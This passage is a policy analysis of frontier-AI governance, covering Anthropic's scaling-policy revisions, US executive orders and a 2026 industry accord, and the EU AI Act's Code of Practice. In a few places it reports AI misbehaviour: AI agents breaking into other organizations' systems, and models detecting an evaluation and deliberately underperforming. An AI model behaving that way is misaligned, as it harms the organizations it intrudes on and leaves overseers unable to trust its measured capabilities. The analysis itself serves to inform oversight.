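- Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
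- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good overall.

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to adopt any competitor's safeguard that is much better and costs about the same, but it did not promise to delay while doing so.

These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the company presumably expects it. They also don't cover cases in which Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, and the company warned that it would often lack the information to judge this. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to do more when it didn't know whether a model was dangerous, whereas version 3.0 lets it continue when it doesn't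 know enough about its competitors.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. They also think it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to maintain even the safeguards it promises unconditionally.

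### What later versions changed

Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy by July 2026. With version 3.1, in April, it said that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and that this had also been true under version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its commitments don't cover. This is a useful statement of intent, but no particular test result triggers it.

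The company used this freedom. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security guardrails. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, he said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had acted "proactively". A company can slow down for good reasons without a scaling condition, but outsiders then have no stated threshold to check the decision against.

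Anthropic also kept revising its definition of a highly capable model. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly because of automated research and in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

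In July Anthropic decided that the definition would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. It reasoned that progress would not necessarily accelerate if the two forces continued to offset each other. That is a reasonable way to identify runaway self-improvement, but the same definition determines when Anthropic must delay and when it must seek outside review. AI systems could therefore do a large part of the company's research without triggering either duty.

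### Reports and goals in place of a pause

Anthropic offered more disclosure in exchange for the weaker condition. Under version 3.0, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. The reports always cover internal models that carry out large-scale research on their own. A Risk Report goes further than a system card because Anthropic has to assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions in this structured way.

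The reports don't control releases, however. Anthropic publishes them on a schedule separate from its model releases, and when it releases a significantly more capable model, it only has to discuss how that model changes the earlier analysis. It could conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk and still release one, on the grounds that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. In that case it has to describe its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under the old rule, the chief executive only had to inform them.

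Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would have the same effect as a pause. Stopping work would show that a company took the danger seriously and might push governments to act, whereas announcing an unacceptable risk and carrying on would attract much less attention.

Anthropic must get external review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that an outside reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees a nearly unredacted report. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days and can't prevent public disagreement. But the reviewer can't delay anything. Anthropic called the process an experiment because no established organizations do this work. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to hire such organizations would help create them.

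In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the right to request an external review and to approve the reviewers. But in July it stopped giving the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, citing the company's growing size and the sensitivity of some material. It promised the complete report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic had relied on employees to object if a public report hid too much, and fewer of them can now check it against the complete report.

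The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments. It hopes they will push teams to finish difficult work, as the deadlines in the older policy did.

There is some early evidence that they can. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, after comparing its system with bounties that had run from April to September. The comparison meant that the company could clearly have failed,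 although Anthropic judged the result itself. Some goals were much easier. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals after launching them.

In October Anthropic also announced in the Roadmap that it was working on a policy framework for the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company thinks rules against deploying dangerous models may need to be combined with measures on the speed of research. The framework could restore a form of scaling condition if it contains limits that a test result can trigger.

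### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped create if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0 after joining Anthropic. He called the move away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally the biggest change in the policy. His main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on every frontier developer, so if one careful company pauses and the others continue, the least careful companies determine the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose influence over policy and the ability to study the most capable models.

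Williams and Freund accepted that this problem was real, but said that if only regulation could solve it, as Anthropic argued, the company should campaign hard for regulation. They thought its efforts fell short of that. Karnofsky thought that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". The original plan had depended on governments turning voluntary promises into law, and he thought political support for slowing AI down had turned out much weaker than he had hoped.

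Another reason was that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. Clear thresholds would have weakened this incentive, but Anthropic's were hard to apply. In version 2.2 it had already admitted that it was unsure where to set the threshold for weapons, and that the comparison with 2023 was difficult to make in practice. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective.

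Two weeks later the company removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. Crossing the lower threshold would not have caused a pause by itself, though to a sceptic it looks as if the company removed the threshold just before crossing it. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Before the rewrite, the company had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, which partly overlap with that case. But it gave up the duty to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

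Karnofsky also argued that fixed requirements distorted safety work. Anthropic's experience with its first policy, which required full testing every three months, gives this some support. The company found that the schedule pushed teams to test often rather than improve their tests, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. A review of the first year found several small breaches. One set of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic prompting techniques, and tests in one area had not been designed to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. The delay was harmless but still counted as a breach under the fixed schedule. The missing techniques are more serious because they could make a model seem less capable than it is.

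Safeguards raised a larger problem. Karnofsky stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and said that Level 5, the highest on RAND's scale, was not currently possible. If a company can't meet a standard however much it spends, promising to meet it in effect commits the company to stopping. Supporters of a strict scaling condition wanted companies to stop in that situation, so for them the difficulty of the standard is no reason to drop it.

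### Was the old promise ever unconditional?

Many critics objected less to these arguments than to how Anthropic had presented its policy. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had said the policy bound the company in advance. Others said people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause on its own. But he said he had always expected the policy to change radically, and that his earlier writing had presented voluntary commitments as a route to regulation, with exceptions in case competitors were careless.

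The older texts partly support each side. The first version, from September 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example of a "clearly bad actor" whose reckless scaling was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Readers who took that version as a promise to pause regardless of what ordinary competitors did were right.

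In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably. A footnote in version 2.2 applies it when any developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in urging the US government to act. Williams and Freund note that this change made the commitment formally conditional. But Anthropic still described the policy on its first page as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and far more people will have read that description than the footnote on page 13.

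The policy's revision clause was broader still. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose any change, and the board could approve it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic only had to publish the new text before it took effect and list the differences. The clause gave the pause no special protection, so the company could remove the pause by the same procedure it had used in May 2025 to amend a footnote. Version 3.0 loosened the notice requirement, so Anthropic can now publish a change on the day it takes effect.

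Anthropic had already used this procedure to make the policy more flexible. Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was safe enough, and it stopped treating an early ability to replicate without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the current one. Version 2.2 narrowed the range of insiders the company had to protect the weights from. Each change had a technical explanation, and none removed the pause.

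In February 2026 Anthropic appears to have relied on the revision clause rather than the exception for competitors. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The old exception applied only if a particular competitor did something dangerous or was about to. Under the new policy, Anthropic assumes that competitors may be careless and has to match them only if there is strong evidence that they are careful. The critics are therefore right that the rewrite went well beyond the exceptions in the earlier texts. Defenders can fairly reply that Anthropic always reserved the right to rewrite the policy, but that means the pause depended on the company's continued willingness to keep it.

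Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would make it lose its place at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and disclose more. They preferred the third option because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway.

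This is a good argument for candor, but it doesn't show that the scaling condition survived. It defends the new policy on the assumption that the old condition would have failed when Anthropic needed it. The temptation to understate risk also remains, because Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its models add little to the danger from others. But it must now make that argument in a published report and, when the argument is central to the decision, persuade its board and the Trust.

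### Other companies and the Seoul pledge

Other developers' promises had always varied, as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's early frameworks showed. Many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that some would now weaken their own promises, especially promises to withhold a model, without adopting Risk Reports or Roadmaps in their place. If that happened, Anthropic's own decision would have helped make its prediction of careless competitors more accurate.

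At Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies pledged to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Anthropic listed this pledge in version 2.2 of its policy as one that the policy helped satisfy. Version 3.0 is harder to reconcile with the pledge because it lets Anthropic go ahead when overall risk is high, if the company's own contribution to that risk is small enough. Whether that would break the pledge depends on what Anthropic counts as its threshold, which the pledge left each company to define.

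## The case that federal enforcement power was lost

If developers won't bind themselves to act on a bad test result, only a government can make them. The US government took a step toward that in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their test results. President Trump revoked that order, and his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, makes participation voluntary. The federal part of the program therefore lost its power to compel developers, though that power had always been small.

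### What Order 14110 compelled

Section 4.2 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to demand reports from certain companies. These were companies that were building, or showed an intent to build, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security or public health. They had to keep the government informed about:

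- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results

NIST was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself, but a company that had run none had no results to report.

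Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, the order applied the duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, took about a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations, so that threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

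Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster running at that speed would reach the reporting threshold for models in just under twelve days. The government would thus know who had the hardware for a reportable training run, even if the company had said nothing about its plans.

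The legal force came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies for national defense. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, objected to using a Cold War law to regulate AI testing, especially in an order that also covered discrimination and lost jobs. Biden used a separate emergency power to impose record-keeping duties concerning foreigners who used American cloud services, including to train large models, as he told Congress in *House Document 118-75*.

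All of these duties concerned information. The order gave officials no power to stop a training run, block a release or require a particular safeguard, and it did not define a failing result. A developer could report that its model had helped novices plan a biological attack, describe its precautions and release the model the next day. The order also didn't require developers to hand over their models, and the institute's access came from the voluntary agreements of August 2024.

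The reporting duty was also short-lived. In January 2024 the White House said that the Commerce Department had begun using the act to compel reports. In July the White House added in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that agencies had finished every task due within 270 days on schedule. This shows that officials carried out their instructions but gives little evidence of what they learned. In September the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it did not finalize the rule before Trump revoked the order.

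The revocation therefore ended a disclosure duty about a year after it took effect. The greater loss may have been the further regulation the government could have built on that duty. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) complained that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and many of the program's supporters had hoped it would lead to further regulation. Officials who regularly received test results would have been better placed to argue for rules on how to respond to bad ones.

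### What Order 14409 offers instead

Trump almost signed a stricter order than the one he issued on 2 June. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the administration withdrew a draft on 21 May after the president reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The draft would have asked developers to share certain models with the government for up to 90 days before release, and the signed order reduced this to 30.

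Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up classified benchmarks for models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA director would use the benchmarks to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". Through the framework, a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government early access and help choose the "trusted partners" that would use the model next.

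| Question | Order 14110, October 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a published computing threshold, until Commerce chose other criteria | Models that the NSA director designates on the basis of classified benchmarks |
| Which dangers? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence over events, self-replication | Advanced cyber capabilities |
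| What does the government get? | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model |
| When? | Continuously, including before training | For up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Must the developer take part? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| Can officials block a release? | No | No, and section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing |

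The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the public may have to wait much longer. Anthropic had released its Mythos model in roughly this way, to a small group of technology companies and banks, and was still expanding that group when Trump signed the order. A staged release could give the government months to study a model before the public got it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a single day and still be within the framework.

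Order 14409 improves on its predecessor in some ways. Access to a model is more useful to a tester than a company's account of its own tests. A capability threshold is also closer to what the program's founders wanted than a computing threshold, which misses dangerous models trained with little computing power. But the new threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never meet it. The government also keeps the benchmarks secret. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that officials might therefore expand or narrow their review without telling the public.

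The order requires nothing further once a model qualifies, whereas an if-then commitment would require stronger safeguards or a delay until they work. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. It also noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and provided no new money. The agencies wrote a framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it closes these gaps.

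Section 3(c) of the executive order is the clearest evidence for the claim that the federal government gave up enforcement. Under this clause, nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use Section 3 to require the proof of safety that Hassett had suggested in May. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concluded that the administration wanted to see what advanced models could do without having to approve them, and that this was better for industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

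Still, section 3(c) limits only how officials may read section 3. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority, and in 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such prosecutions are real enforcement, but they come after a crime and don't depend on test results.

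### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

Companies made voluntary promises before Biden's order too. Seven signed commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later. CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven* describes promises to test models with outside experts, share information about risks with governments and other companies, protect unreleased models and reward people who found flaws. O'Brien and Miller noted in their Associated Press report on the signing that the commitments didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

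It isn't clear how much the voluntary commitments changed what the companies did. By late 2024 the companies had made progress on red-teaming and cybersecurity, but less on public reporting, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and they might have done some of this work anyway. When FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would keep their promises under Trump, only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

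On 29 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, Trump signed a new accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
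2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs.

Sanger thought the accord closely echoed the 2023 commitments, but it gives companies a clearer internal structure for acting on problems and explicitly covers alignment, which Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks did not. But none of its four layers includes a report to the government, and Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one. Neither agreement specifies a test result that should delay a model.

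Sanger also reported that the companies had agreed to embed outside experts who could warn of problems during development. That would go well beyond an audit, but the quoted text refers only to an external auditor or evaluator. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators earlier that month, and Anthropic had separately promised to accept them, so the commitment Sanger reported may have come from that proposal or promise.

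The accord's main weakness as a binding document is its wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States argued that nobody could prove a breach of such a sentence. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards. The committee, by contrast, can impose legally binding conditions on foreign investments, and by law its agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

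Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post from AI Central, notes that the accord is 308 words long, sets no deadlines, names no auditors and specifies no consequences. It adds that some of the same companies had spent September calling for much stronger federal oversight. The post suggests the motive may be commercial, because the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps". If Congress did so, the largest companies would already comply, while smaller competitors would have to pay for new auditors and committees. The motive is speculation, but codification would put smaller companies at a cost disadvantage whatever the motive.

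The companies then accepted deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they would put their internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

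These dates address part of the blog's complaint, since outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor. The deadline for hiring the auditor and the deadline for the standards it would presumably check are, oddly, a month apart. The White House announced no penalty for missing either date.

Ben Buchanan helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies. He told Sanger that the Biden administration had known voluntary promises would not be enough, "which is why President Biden followed up with an executive order". Trump's executive order on frontier models, signed before the 2026 accord, was also voluntary.

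### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if a company makes it publicly and breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company told customers that an independent auditor was checking its models but had never hired one, the commission could try to treat the statement as deception.

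Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, considered the accord "laughably toothless", but she rejected the idea that no laws applied to AI companies. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she listed the laws against deceptive practices, hacking and the sale of defective products. The FTC had just confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expected the FTC to demand documents and testimony from executives, a stronger form of compulsion than anything in Order 14409.

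The accord's wording would make such a case hard to bring, because a company can hardly be caught lying about what it believes other companies should do. The text does say the signatories "are committed to doing this", and the December dates are more specific, so the FTC could more easily pursue a company that hired no auditor than one whose audit was poor. But for a first deceptive practice, the FTC usually obtains an order about future conduct, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. The prospect of a lawsuit might also lead a cautious legal department to promise less next time.

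The commission may also be unwilling to use the power it has. Khan doubted that it would act independently, and said in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) that its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, had openly deferred to the president. She is a political opponent of the administration, but its policy gives her some support. The consumer protection lawyer DiResta explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the AI Action Plan told the commission to review old cases that might burden innovation, and that the commission set aside an order against the AI company Rytr. He also notes that the commission still pursues deceptive claims about what AI products can do, so pursuing a false claim about safety testing would fit its remaining priorities fairly well.

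Even a vigorous FTC would hold companies only to what they had chosen to say. If a model did badly on a dangerous-capability evaluation and its developer had promised nothing about that result, the FTC would have no deception to punish.

### Bills after the November elections

Congress could create the power that both orders lacked. By September 2026, its members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most relevant are those that would put CAISI into law and those that would require tests.

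The main sponsor of the first kind is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who according to Roll Call wrote the CAISI bill that the House Science Committee approved in June. That month he also backed a broader bipartisan draft that would have put existing federal programs into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In late November he still hoped to get an AI bill through the House before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the bill would establish CAISI in the Commerce Department and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That law and budget would make the center much harder to close or ignore, but it would still need developers' permission to test their models unless the law also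 gave it authority over them.

The American AI Security Act would go much further. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, or before deploying one it had substantially modified. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model had serious cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

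This would be a federal condition on release, which Order 14110 never contained. A developer could still release its model if the government missed its deadline. That protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through by default. The bill doesn't address training, so a company could presumably keep building a more capable model during the review. Two House committees had received the bill by mid-November. If both chambers don't pass it by early January, it will expire with the current Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

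The elections improved the prospects for a federal law, but not enough to make one likely. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

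Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October. Her party will control the committee from January. At the start of December 2026, however, no federal statute required developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities or to let the government test them.

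### How a voluntary scheme can become binding

A large developer may still find it hard to refuse a government test. Arnold & Porter read Order 14409 as a shift toward hands-on oversight, even though participation is voluntary. The firm stressed that classified government review of frontier models had survived the president's objections to the draft, and advised companies to pay attention to what the order signaled about future policy. On this view, the consequences of refusing a test matter more than the text of section 3(c).

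Refusal could harm a company in several ways. The government can use powers outside the order, as it did when it made Anthropic suspend a model. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. The government is also a large customer. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopted were reliable and controllable. A company that wants this business has a good reason to let the NSA examine its models. If most developers accept audits, a court may also come to treat audits as part of reasonable care.

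This is a plausible account of why companies would cooperate, and five developers have agreed to CAISI testing without a law requiring it. But it describes bargaining power that officials can use or not as they choose. With Karnofsky's tripwires, a developer was supposed to know in advance which test result would hold back a model. Under the present arrangement, a company on bad terms with the White House could face restrictions that a well-connected competitor avoids with a similar model.

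## The case that the program moved into law: the European Union

The European Union has written into law much of what the United States leaves to bargaining. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a developer's test results, run its own tests, and make the developer withdraw the model from the European market. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers that don't comply.

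A code of practice published alongside the Act goes further. Developers that sign it promise not to develop, release or use a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, which amounts to a scaling condition. If the Commission can enforce that promise, the program has gained the legal backing that METR and Karnofsky thought it would need. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 paper that set out the program, also helped lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter.

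### Which models the Act covers and what developers must do

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a highly capable model could cause serious, large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

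The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. That threshold is a tenth of the main one in Biden's Executive Order 14110, and low enough to cover a model like GPT-4.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold as training methods improve. These powers partly solve the problem of dangerous models trained with little computing power, if someone notices them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the rules also cover open-source models with systemic risk.

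Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* notes that developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. This exception matters less as developers replace their older models.

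Article 55 doesn't name a capability at which a developer must stop. The duty to reduce risk could require a delay if no other measure were enough, but the article doesn't specify which test result would require one.

The Act also has a gap in its coverage of unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe must notify the Commission during development. But a company that kept a model to itself and used it to speed up its own research might have no obligations to the Commission, even though Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay focus on the danger of such use.

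### The Commission's powers

The Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models and exercises it through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission can start by requesting a developer's technical documentation, risk assessments and any other information needed to check compliance, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*.

If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of member state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses access, whereas CAISI and UK AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees.

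Article 93 sets out what the Commission can then request:

1. steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU
2. measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
3. limits on the model's availability, or its withdrawal or recall

The first item doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission therefore seems to need its own evaluation before it can request a particular safeguard against such a risk, even if the developer's tests have already revealed the danger. The third item has no such condition, but everything the Commission requests must be "necessary and appropriate", and a recall is a drastic first step. Europe's capacity to test models thus limits its power to require safeguards.

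The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading information, withholds access or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. Article 101 limits the fine to 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The developer has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A very rich company might choose to pay the fine rather than delay its best model, but the Commission could still seek the model's withdrawal.

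If a developer in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that commitment legally binding and close the case. A developer could, for instance, commit to withholding a model from the public until its safeguards withstood a specified test. This would be an if-then commitment backed by a fine, which neither the White House accord nor any company's own policy provides.

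The EU amended parts of the Act through its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital rules, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendments to Articles 51, 92, 93 or 101. The powers over frontier models therefore appear to be unchanged.

### How the Code of Practice turns a test into a decision

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes how developers can meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that signs must first write a framework, much like the frontier safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

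For each systemic risk, the framework divides models into tiers according to what they can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer describes the safeguards that each tier would need and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It can use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that the code singles out:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
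- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The code's list of risks includes loss of control, which Lutnick left out of his examples for CAISI, and the cyber, radiological and nuclear risks that Anthropic dropped from its own policy. Because Anthropic has signed the code, it still has to define tiers for these risks in the framework it gives the AI Office.

Suppose a developer suspects its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It first works out how such an attack might unfold, then tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, which might include an uplift study like the one Karnofsky described. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions can miss unexpected abilities. Samwald and colleagues also count it as a form of deception when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

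The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate may give numerical ranges for both, or only a single word such as "moderate". This flexibility is sensible when the science is weak, but it will make different developers' estimates hard to compare.

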